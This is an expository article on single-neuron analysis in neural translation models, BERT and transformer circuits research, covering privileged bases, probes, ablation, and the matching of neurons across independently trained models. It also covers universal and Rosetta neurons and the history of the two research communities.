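# Single-neuron analysis in neural machine translation, BERT and transformer circuits research

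## What counts as a neuron in translation models, BERT and circuits research

Single-neuron analysis studies what individual units in an artificial neural network respond to and what the network uses them for. A language network turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and transforms that vector layer by layer. In the loosest usage, each number in these vectors is the activation of one neuron. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions, without anyone assigning roles to the units, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether a given unit does anything a person could name, such as switching on inside parentheses.

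Two research communities have studied individual neurons in language networks. The first formed around 2018 at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) and MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its members, including Yonatan Belinkov, Fahim Dalvi, Nadir Durrani and Hassan Sajjad, started with machine translation and moved on to BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018. They asked which units carry linguistic properties such as tense, number or a word's position in its sentence. The second community grew out of the Circuits project, which tried to reverse-engineer an image classifier piece by piece. A circuit here is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic extended this work to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*,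 though at first they had little success finding neurons they could interpret. Opinion has since shifted. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons had been workable units of analysis all along.

Cognitive scientists have long debated whether representations are localist or distributed. In a localist account, one unit stands for one concept, while in a distributed account, a concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, present their study as a contribution to this debate. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, credit the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1986) with the point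 that concepts need not line up with single neurons, although their own results favour neurons as units. If coding is localist, one unit should be enough to read a property from, and removing that unit should destroy the property, but neither should hold if coding is fully distributed.

### Three networks and their neurons

A neural translation system of the mid-2010s has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence word by word and updates a vector, its hidden state, after each word. The decoder then produces the target sentence word by word. In the simple version that Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) describe in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, the encoder compresses the whole sentence into one fixed-length vector. The systems that Bau and colleagues studied add attention, which gives the decoder access to the encoder's hidden state at every source word.

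Both halves are usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM layer keeps two vectors, a memory $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$, and Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write its update at step $t$ as

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g, \qquad h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The network computes $f$, $i$, $o$ and $g$ from the current input and the previous hidden state. The vector $g$ holds proposed new contents. The other three are gates with values between 0 and 1: $f$ sets how much old memory survives, $i$ how much new content enters, and $o$ how much of the memory shows in $h_t$. For Bau and colleagues a neuron is one coordinate of the hidden state in the encoder's top layer.

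BERT is a transformer, a design without word-by-word recurrence. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, also called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), transform the vector at each position separately. BERT takes in a whole passage at once, so every position can draw on words to its left and right, and its training task is to fill in hidden words. Each layer outputs one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). In most BERT studies, a neuron is one coordinate of that output. In their survey of the field, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) define a neuron more broadly, as a single output dimension of any component.

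Decoder language models, the family that includes GPT-3, are transformers that predict the next token from the preceding ones. Circuits researchers describe them in terms of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A token enters as a vector, each attention layer and each MLP layer adds its result, and a final matrix converts the sum into scores for the next token. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the MLP layer as

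$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector after rescaling, the $W$ matrices and $b$ vectors are learned, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. An MLP neuron is one of the numbers $\sigma$ outputs. Row $j$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ determines which inputs activate neuron $j$, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the vector the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by its activation. Many recent models use a gated variant called SwiGLU, in which the activation is the product of two linear projections of $x$, only one of which passes through the nonlinearity. The Goodfire study examines neurons of this kind in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

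| Line of work | What it calls a neuron | Number in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Translation (Bau and colleagues) | A coordinate of the LSTM hidden state | 500 in the encoder's top layer |
| BERT (Sajjad and colleagues) | A coordinate of a layer's output | 768 per layer in BERT base |
| Circuits (Gurnee and colleagues) | A unit inside an MLP layer, after the nonlinearity | 98,304 in all of GPT2-medium |

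"Hidden-state dimension" is a less ambiguous name for a neuron in translation and BERT research, and "MLP neuron" is a less ambiguous name for one in circuits research. BERT also has MLP neurons, which a few studies have examined, but they are distinct from a BERT layer's output. Elhage and colleagues point out that what the BERT literature calls embeddings is the residual stream.

### Why the choice of axes matters

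Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. A plural noun gives (1, 0) and a past-tense verb gives (0, 1), so the first coordinate looks like a plural neuron. If we rotate the space by 45 degrees, the noun becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the verb becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Both coordinates now respond to both properties, so neither is a plural neuron.

Whether this rotation changes anything real depends on what the network does next. If the next step only multiplies the vector $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, one can build the reverse rotation into the weights. Writing $R$ for the rotation,

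$$(W R^{-1})(R h) = W h$$

so every later number stays the same. The two networks compute the same function, yet one has a plural neuron and the other has none. The localist question then has no answer, because the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom. The common function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, and a reverse rotation in the neighbouring weights generally can't correct this. Circuits researchers call a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mostly reserve the word "neuron" for these axes, and argue that it makes sense to ask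 whether a neuron is interpretable only in a privileged basis. They add that a privileged basis encourages the network to align its representations with the axes but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) provides some evidence of this alignment in MLP neurons, because single neurons predicted properties of the input better than random combinations of neurons did.

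The LSTM state in translation models also has privileged axes, since its gates and tanh act on each coordinate separately. In BERT's residual stream, layers read and write through full matrices, which can absorb a rotation of the whole stream. The case for calling a single coordinate a neuron is therefore stronger in translation models than in BERT, even though the same research group studied both in much the same way.

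In practice the stream's axes are not quite arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 stream coordinates and found that 20 to 60 of them reached extreme values in a typical layer. If the axes were arbitrary, a large signal should spread over many coordinates. They suspected the normalisation step, but the outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. Rotating this altered model after training barely changed its loss. Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers learned equally well, so the network does not need privileged axes to work. By elimination, they came to suspect Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Adam Optimizer Causes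 Privileged Basis in Transformer*, supports this suspicion. A 12-million-parameter model reproduced the outliers when trained with Adam, and switching to plain gradient descent for training removed the privileged basis.

BERT's hidden-state dimensions are therefore at most weakly privileged. The experiments used decoder models, but BERT has the same additive residual stream and its training also used Adam. A few unusually large coordinates are also not evidence that coordinates in general represent nouns or tenses. A study that finds a grammatical property in a few BERT dimensions may well be right about that trained network, but the architecture gave little reason to expect the result, and a comparison with random directions would be useful.

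### Features, probes and ablations

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations, and a neuron might stand for one. Features have proved hard to define exactly. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions and leans towards calling a feature any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper acknowledges that this is slightly circular, which matters for single-neuron research because the definition presupposes that neurons and features would match if there were enough neurons.

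A neuron that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and one that responds to several apparently unrelated concepts is polysemantic. A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Tigges and colleagues note that a neuron's label can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may share a pattern nobody has spotted yet.

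The translation and BERT researchers relied mainly on probes to find features. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), for example, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues recorded a translation model's activations for each word, trained a logistic regression to predict the word's part of speech, and used the regression's weights as a guide to which neurons mattered. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A probe with enough training data may also partly learn the task by itself.

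Ablation tests more directly whether the network uses a neuron. To remove the neuron's contribution, the researcher sets its activation to zero, to its average or to a value from another input, then measures how much the network's output worsens. Bau and colleagues call this erasure. A drop in performance shows that the network was relying on the neuron, but the absence of a drop is harder to interpret because other neurons may carry the same information.

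### The first named neurons

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel source code, then coloured the text by the value of individual memory cells. One cell started high at each new line and decayed until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the parentheses after an "if" in the code. The quote cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100, so its behaviour had generalised to longer spans than training could directly reinforce. This evidence relies on a person picking the cells and judging the patterns in the coloured text.

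Shi and colleagues wanted to know why neural translations come out at about the right length. They began with a toy network of four LSTM units that copied strings of a's and b's. One unit fell by about 1.0 for each letter read and rose again for each letter written, and the network ended the string when that unit reached zero. The steps were not exactly 1.0, which explains why a string of 28 b's came back as 27. In a full English–French system with 1,000 units per layer, length was concentrated in a few units rather than tracked by a single one. The best single unit in the encoder's second layer accounted for 89.4% of the variance in length so far, two units for 93.6%, and the whole layer for 98.1%.

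The best-known early discovery is the sentiment neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews. Although the training used no sentiment labels, one unit separated positive from negative film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096. They inferred from this small gap that the one unit held nearly all the information the model retained about sentiment.

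That inference does not hold, because the other units held enough information about sentiment to make the sentiment neuron dispensable for classification. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained. Accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences, went from 91.76% to 91.87%. With the sentiment neuron alone it was 88.52%, and classifiers given 100 randomly chosen neurons usually did better. That comparison is lopsided, and the neuron is plainly unusual if it takes about 100 others to match it.

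Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's input but left it in the language model, so their result doesn't show what the neuron does when the model generates text. Radford and colleagues had tested this directly by fixing the neuron's value during generation. At 1, the model wrote favourable reviews, and at −1 it wrote mostly unfavourable ones with some praise. The sentiment neuron could therefore steer what the model wrote, even though a classifier using the model's activations could do without it.

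## Matching neurons across independently trained models

Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and data end up with different weights. If a neuron in one has a close counterpart in the other, the match is unlikely to be due to chance, and the neuron probably tracks something that helps with the task. Researchers studying translation models and BERT have used this reasoning to decide which neurons to study, and so have transformer circuits researchers. The approach needs no labelled data and no prior guess about what the neurons represent.

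The method comes from computer vision. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers from different random starting weights, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They computed the Pearson correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in the same layer of another, over the same images. This correlation is 1 when two quantities rise and fall in proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one falls in proportion as the other rises. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but 17% of first-layer units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share reached 92% in the fourth layer before dropping to 75% in the fifth.

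Li and colleagues also tested whether a network lacked the information carried by the other network's unmatched units. They predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. About five units were enough to predict a typical unit in the first layer, and two or three in the second. They concluded that the networks learn the same small subspaces but divide them among units differently. For example, one network might represent human faces with six units and another with five, which leaves one unit without a match. The prediction worked poorly from the third layer up, for reasons they could not explain. Most of the unmatched units were in those layers, so the evidence for their conclusion is weakest there.

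### Four rankings for translation neurons

Bau and colleagues applied the idea to translation. They trained 18 models on a corpus of United Nations documents, three for each of six tasks: translating English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and copying English into English. They trained each model on a different set of 500,000 sentences. The neurons are the 500 hidden-state dimensions in the top layer of each model's two-layer LSTM encoder. Because every model takes English input, they could run the same test sentences through all 18 encoders and compare the activations word by word.

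Write $x_i^m$ for the activation of neuron $i$ in model $m$ and $\rho$ for the Pearson correlation over all words. The simplest score, MaxCorr, is the neuron's best match anywhere:

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

One good counterpart in one other model is enough for a high score. MinCorr is stricter. It takes the neuron's best match in each of the other models and keeps the worst of these:

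$$\mathrm{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m}\, \max_{j} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

The vertical bars mean that a strong negative correlation counts as a match. This makes sense for an LSTM because flipping the sign of a hidden-state dimension and undoing the flip in the neighbouring weights doesn't change what the network computes.

The other two methods allow for information that sits in one neuron here and in several neurons there. Regression ranking (LinReg) predicts the neuron from the whole layer of another model and ranks neurons by the remaining error, lowest first:

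$$\mathrm{error}(x_i^m) = \min_{w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(x_i^m - w^\top x^{m'} - b\right)^2\right]$$

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) gives up single neurons altogether. It first reduces each layer to the directions that account for 99% of its variance, giving $\tilde{x}^m$ and $\tilde{x}^{m'}$. It then looks for the pair of directions, one in each model, whose activations correlate most:

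$$(a_1, b_1) = \arg\max_{a,\,b}\; \rho\left(a^\top \tilde{x}^m,\; b^\top \tilde{x}^{m'}\right)$$

The method finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This produces a ranked list of directions, each of which can combine all 500 neurons.

### Erasing the shared neurons

To test the rankings, Bau and colleagues set neurons to zero at every source word before the decoder ran, starting from the top or bottom of each list. They measured the drop in translation quality with BLEU, which scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by counting the short word sequences it shares with a human one. In an English–Spanish model, erasing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, a severe loss, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. MaxCorr, MinCorr and regression ranking gave similar results, and MaxCorr showed the same pattern for other language pairs.

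Translation quality therefore depends most on the neurons that models share. Part of the gap may come from setting activations to zero, though. This changes a neuron whose activation is usually far from zero more than one whose activation stays near zero, regardless of the information each carries. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average would have been a fairer comparison.

Erasing five SVCCA directions lowered the score by about 15 points, roughly as much as erasing 50 single neurons. So although single neurons matter, much of what the models share lies along directions that involve multiple neurons.

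### What the top neurons respond to

Many of the top neurons track a word's position in the sentence. For one English–Spanish model, Bau and colleagues calculated how much of each neuron's variance is explained by the word's position and how much by its identity. Position explained 92% of the variance of neuron 464, and word identity explained 94% of the variance of neuron 260. Position explained most of the variance in eight of the top ten neurons ranked by MinCorr, but in only three of the top ten ranked by regression, where word identity explained most of it in the other seven. Nine of the top ten SVCCA directions also mainly followed word identity. Bau and colleagues infer that position is simple enough for a few neurons to represent, whereas word identity tends to be spread over many.

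They then looked for grammatical properties in the 15 translation models. For each property, they fitted a simple statistical model to one neuron at a time and measured how well it predicted the labels.

**Parentheses.** In most models, one neuron stood out for detecting words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. The best of these had an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 means finding every such word with no false alarms. The second-best neuron in the same model usually scored far lower. MaxCorr placed the best parenthesis neuron among the top 40 of 500 in 13 of the 15 models. The two exceptions, one French and one Arabic, were also the two models where the best neuron was weak (F1 of 0.37 and 0.38) and barely ahead of the second. This may explain why MinCorr ranked parenthesis neurons lower. A neuron's MinCorr score depends on the worst-matching model, so one model without a clear parenthesis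 neuron lowers the scores of parenthesis neurons in all the others.

A neuron in an English–Arabic model had positive activations on present-tense verbs and negative ones on past-tense verbs, with an F1 score of 0.56. It handled the irregular form "held", so it was not relying only on the ending "-ed", but it also responded weakly to plural nouns such as "videos". Its closest counterparts in other models were all among the top five tense neurons in their own models. The strongest correlations were −0.69 for French and 0.66 for Arabic, but only −0.51 for Chinese, which has no explicit tense marking, and −0.33 for the English copying models. Bau and colleagues suggest that tense neurons develop when translating into the target language requires them. The evidence for this is weak, because correlations also varied a lot between models of the same language pair. The three Spanish correlations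 were 0.56, 0.36 and 0.22, and the lowest is weaker than the strongest among the copying models.

Every model had a neuron that predicted, with 64% to 79% accuracy, whether a word begins a noun phrase, continues one or is outside one. MaxCorr ranked 12 of these 15 neurons in its top 50. The other rankings placed most of them lower.

Matching also found neurons that respond to unexpected properties. One responded to numbers only at the start of a sentence, apparently because UN documents number their paragraphs. A probe finds only properties that someone has labelled in advance, and probably nobody would have labelled this one. Bau and colleagues later changed translations by setting the activations of tense, number and gender neurons.

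### From LSTMs to BERT

Several members of the same group later applied the idea behind MaxCorr to pretrained language models. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with GPT-2, XLNet and other models, including the LSTM-based ELMo. For each hidden-state dimension in a layer, they found the most correlated dimension in another layer, then averaged these correlations. The averages were high between layers of the same model and low between models, but measures that compare whole layers showed fairly strong similarity across models. Wu and colleagues summarise this as similar representations with different individual neurons.

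This is roughly what one would expect of a transformer's residual stream. A coordinate carries over from one layer to the next within a model, but the stream's axes are at most weakly privileged, so there is little reason to expect a separately trained model to put the same information on a single axis. The models also differed in training data and objective, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confounder. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how well neurons match when only the random seed changes.

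### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons under conditions that favoured finding matches. They took five GPT2-medium models that differed only in the random seed and looked at MLP neurons, whose axes the nonlinearity singles out. They correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens of text.

Among 98,304 candidates, the best match will look fairly good even if neurons are nothing special. To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation and replaces each neuron with an arbitrary mixture of the layer's neurons. They then searched these mixtures for the best match. The difference between the two searches is the neuron's excess correlation:

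$$\mathrm{Excess}_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{m=1}^{K} \left( \mathrm{best}_i^m - \mathrm{baseline}_i^m \right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of other models, $\mathrm{best}_i^m$ is the neuron's highest correlation with any single neuron in model $m$, and $\mathrm{baseline}_i^m$ is its highest correlation with any of the random mixtures in that model. A neuron scores highly only if single neurons in the other models match it much better than mixtures do. Unlike in MaxCorr, a strong negative correlation does not count as a match. The activation of an MLP neuron in GPT-2 can be strongly positive but only slightly negative, so two neurons with opposite activation patterns do not serve the same function.

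Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they noted that no principle dictates this threshold. About 1.3% of the neurons passed (1,253 of 98,304), compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small. A neuron that matched well in one model usually matched well in all four models, with its best and worst matches differing by only 0.049 in correlation on average. The best match also tended to be at a similar depth in the network.

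The universal neurons were usually off and occasionally very active, as one would expect from a detector of one specific thing. Their activations before the nonlinearity had high skew and high kurtosis (a measure of how much extreme values dominate). The other neurons had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, the values for a bell curve. Universal neurons also had larger weights. Training penalised large weights, so these neurons were presumably useful enough to outweigh the penalty.

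To sort the universal neurons into families, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit or is a plural noun. Each test assigns a yes or no to every token, and the score is the share of the neuron's variance that the answer explains:

$$1 - \frac{(1-p)\,\sigma^2(v \mid \text{no}) + p\,\sigma^2(v \mid \text{yes})}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

where $v$ is the neuron's activation and $p$ the fraction of tokens with a yes. Bau and colleagues had used the same kind of measure for position and word identity. The main families were these:

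- Unigram neurons respond to one word or word piece and sit mostly in the first two layers. A subgroup responds to single letters and to tokens that begin with them, and covers 18 of the 26 letters.
- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6.
- Position neurons depend on how far into the text the token is, whatever the token may be.
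- Syntax neurons respond to negation, plurals or verb forms, much like the neurons in the translation models.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as medical abstracts, places in Canada or text in languages other than English.

Many universal neurons had near-duplicates within the same model. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that respond to the token marking the start of a text. They also studied the neurons' output weights and found that some neurons raise or lower the probability of particular groups of tokens.

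### How the measures disagree

Suppose a neuron's best matches in three other models have correlations of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, and its baseline is 0.2 in each. Its MaxCorr is 0.9, which would put it near the top of most lists, and its MinCorr is 0.4. Its matches average 0.67, so its excess correlation is 0.47, just below the threshold for a universal neuron. A second neuron with matches of 0.6 in all three models and a baseline of 0.05 has a lower MaxCorr, 0.6, but its excess correlation is 0.55, so it counts as universal.

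The measures give different results because they define recurrence differently. MaxCorr is high for a neuron that recurs in at least one other model, MinCorr for one that recurs in all of them, and excess correlation for one that recurs on average, specifically as a single neuron. MaxCorr suits an exploratory search, where a false lead does little harm. Excess correlation is better for estimating what share of neurons recur because it has a baseline, although the estimate still depends heavily on the threshold.

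The share of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the threshold. In a follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined five GPT2-small models at three points in training. At the last of these, 300,000 steps, 11.33% of neurons were universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% with 0.5 and 2.41% with 0.6. They scored each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four. The first neuron in the example above would therefore count as universal with respect to the model where its match is 0.9, but not the one where it is 0.4.

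### When universal neurons appear and what removing them does

Nandan and colleagues found that 4.74% of neurons were already universal at 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through training, and that the share then rose slowly to 5.71%. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the layers just before the middle.

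The number of matching neurons can change most early in training. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared two versions of Pythia-410M, an open language model, trained from different random seeds. They counted mutual nearest neighbours, pairs of neurons that are each other's best match, which they call Rosetta neurons. There were 106 pairs before training, 9,770 after 1,000 steps, 3,787 after 10,000 and about 5,150 from 25,000 steps onward. In this model, many pairs therefore formed very early and later stopped matching.

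Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' outputs to zero and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. This fits the families described above, because many first-layer universal neurons identify the current word, and every later layer depends on that information.

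The result for their comparison group is harder to accept. They report that removing all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. If so, GPT2-small can lose about 94% of its MLP neurons with little effect, which would be a far more surprising discovery than the one in the paper. More likely, the control removed fewer neurons than the description suggests. If so, it doesn't support the claim that non-universal neurons hardly matter, though the finding that universal neurons matter can still stand.

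### Model size and the shrinking share

Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether larger models have proportionally fewer universal neurons, which would explain why GPT2-medium had a smaller share than GPT2-small. They had too few models to tell. Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of models from four families, with sizes from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of Rosetta neurons grew with the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With ten times as many neurons, a model has three to five times as many matched ones, so their share falls by half or more. The pattern disappeared in untrained networks and when the researchers shuffled the text positions in one of the two models, so the matching procedure alone does not produce it.

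| Study | Model | Criterion for a match | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT2-small | Excess above 0.5, averaged over other seeds | 4.16% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Same | 1.26% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT2-medium | Same | 1.27% |
| Nandan and colleagues | GPT2-small, 300,000 steps | Excess above 0.5 against one other seed | 5.71% |
| Dravid and colleagues | Pythia-14M | Mutual nearest neighbours, two seeds | 16.8% |
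| Dravid and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Same | 8.6% |
| Dravid and colleagues | Pythia-410M | Same | 5.3% |

GPT2-small and Pythia-160M have the same number of MLP neurons, 36,864, yet the share of universal neurons is more than three times as high in GPT2-small, so size can't fully explain the gap that puzzled Gurnee and colleagues. The matching criterion also matters, because mutual nearest neighbours only have to correlate better with each other than with the alternatives, even if the correlation is weak. Dravid and colleagues therefore count many pairs that Gurnee and colleagues would reject.

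Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share with a model of superposition, in which the importance of the feature at rank $r$ falls off as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature, as the ratio of the feature's share of the neuron's variance to everything else in it. They then treat training as if it solved a budgeting problem:

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r r^{-\beta} \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

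where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ a constant. The logarithm expresses diminishing returns, since cleaning up a messy signal helps more than polishing a clean one. The solution is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \ \text{ for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}, \qquad r_0 \propto N^{1/\beta}$$

Features ranked above the cutoff $r_0$ get fairly clean neurons. The neurons clean enough to be recognisable in another network are the Rosetta neurons, and their number grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than $N$. Features below the cutoff are still in the network, but each is spread over many neurons in a mixture specific to that training run.

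The observed growth rates don't test this theory much, because one can choose $\beta$ to fit them (values between about 1.4 and 2 work). The theory also predicts that matched neurons become purer as models grow while the rest stay mixed, which is a better test. Dravid and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia when they measured how narrowly a neuron's output weights target particular tokens. One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B distinguished JavaScript from code in other languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, hardly better than random selection at 0.06. This comparison covers only two neurons, so it doesn't establish how common the difference is.

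*Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports the same association with a different measure. Its matching score is a neuron's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in another system, which is MaxCorr when there are two models. Across GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, neurons that scored higher on an automatic interpretability test also tended to have better matches, though the association was weaker than in vision models.

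### Does an unmatched neuron lack a role?

Gurnee and colleagues take their finding that only 1–5% of neurons recur across seeds as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does. That conclusion follows only if a neuron must recur in other networks to be a useful unit of analysis. But a neuron's role depends on what activates it and what its output changes within its own network. Comparing seeds shows whether training reliably produces a neuron with that role. A neuron that responds only to chess notation would be just as easy to name if no other seed had one.

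An unmatched neuron may also share part of its role with neurons in other models. Suppose a neuron in one model responds to French text and dates, while a neuron in another responds to French text and recipes. If the three features are independent and contribute equally to the variance, the two neurons correlate at 0.5. Subtracting any positive baseline puts the excess below the threshold, although both neurons detect French. Correlation also gives little weight to rare inputs, so it can miss a shared response to them. And if one network uses two neurons for a role that another fills with one, all three neurons may lack a close match, as in the example of the face units.

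The low share of matched neurons is evidence against the idea that most neurons are natural units that any training run would find. If they were, five models with the same architecture and data should agree on far more than a few per cent of them. The unmatched neurons' activations also follow a bell curve, which is more typical of a sum of many small independent influences than of a clean detector. This evidence is only suggestive, because a neuron that tracks something graded, such as how formal a text is, can also have a smooth distribution.

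A match doesn't guarantee that a neuron is important. For example, 105 neurons respond to the start of a text, and each recurs in other models, but removing any one of them would probably make little difference. The erasure results show that matched neurons matter more as a group. For a single neuron, a match is a good reason to look closer, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant.

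### Links between the two communities

The correlation method for matching neurons passed from vision to translation to GPT-2. Bau and colleagues, who studied translation models, credited Li and colleagues, who studied vision models. Gurnee and colleagues later used a very similar formula on GPT-2. They describe their correlation experiment as inspired by earlier work and name both groups among their sources.

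Circuits researchers and established language researchers did not always get along so well. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the divide to the history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", the usual name among circuits researchers for their field. Chris Olah coined it while working on image classifiers, to distinguish circuit analysis from methods that highlight important pixels. The approach was new in vision, but when circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, others had already been studying neurons, probes and interventions there for years. The paper argues that the difference between the communities became mainly cultural. Many newcomers came from outside language research, often because they were concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. Established researchers complained on social media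 that the newcomers were reinventing known methods.

Yonatan Belinkov, joint first author of the translation study, was one of the critics. In 2023 he objected that a paper on controlling language models ignored about five years of relevant work. He also tried to bring the groups together by inviting circuits researchers to submit to BlackboxNLP, the interpretability workshop he had helped to found. A year later he and Wes Gurnee and Neel Nanda were among the co-authors of a study of neurons that regulate a model's confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Shahar Katz and Belinkov had noticed final-layer neurons in GPT-2 with large weights but little direct effect on which token comes next. Gurnee and colleagues then found the same neurons independently and named them entropy neurons. The charge of rediscovery is fair for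 those neurons, but not for the matching method that led Gurnee and colleagues to study universal neurons.

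## Ranking neurons in translation models with linear probes, and the NeuroX toolkit

Matching neurons across models shows which ones recur, but not what each one responds to. Dalvi and colleagues, from the same group as the translation study, developed a method called linguistic correlation analysis, which starts with a chosen property, such as being a verb, and looks for the neurons that best predict it. The method relies on the weights of a probe, so it needs text with a label on every word.

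### From a classifier to a ranking

Running the labelled sentences through a trained network gives, for each word $i$, a vector $z_i$ with one number per neuron. A logistic regression then learns to predict the word's label from all these numbers at once, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Each label $l$ has its own list of weights $\theta_l$, one per neuron, and the classifier computes the label's probability as

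$$P_\theta(l \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is small when the classifier gives the correct labels a high probability. The other two penalise large weights, a combination called elastic-net regularisation. The L1 term adds up the absolute values of the weights. Shrinking a weight from 0.1 to 0 lowers this term as much as shrinking one from 2.1 to 2.0, so a neuron that barely helps ends up with a weight of exactly zero. The L2 term adds up the squares, so the first change lowers it by only 0.01 and the second by 0.41. It therefore holds down large weights but rarely removes small ones.

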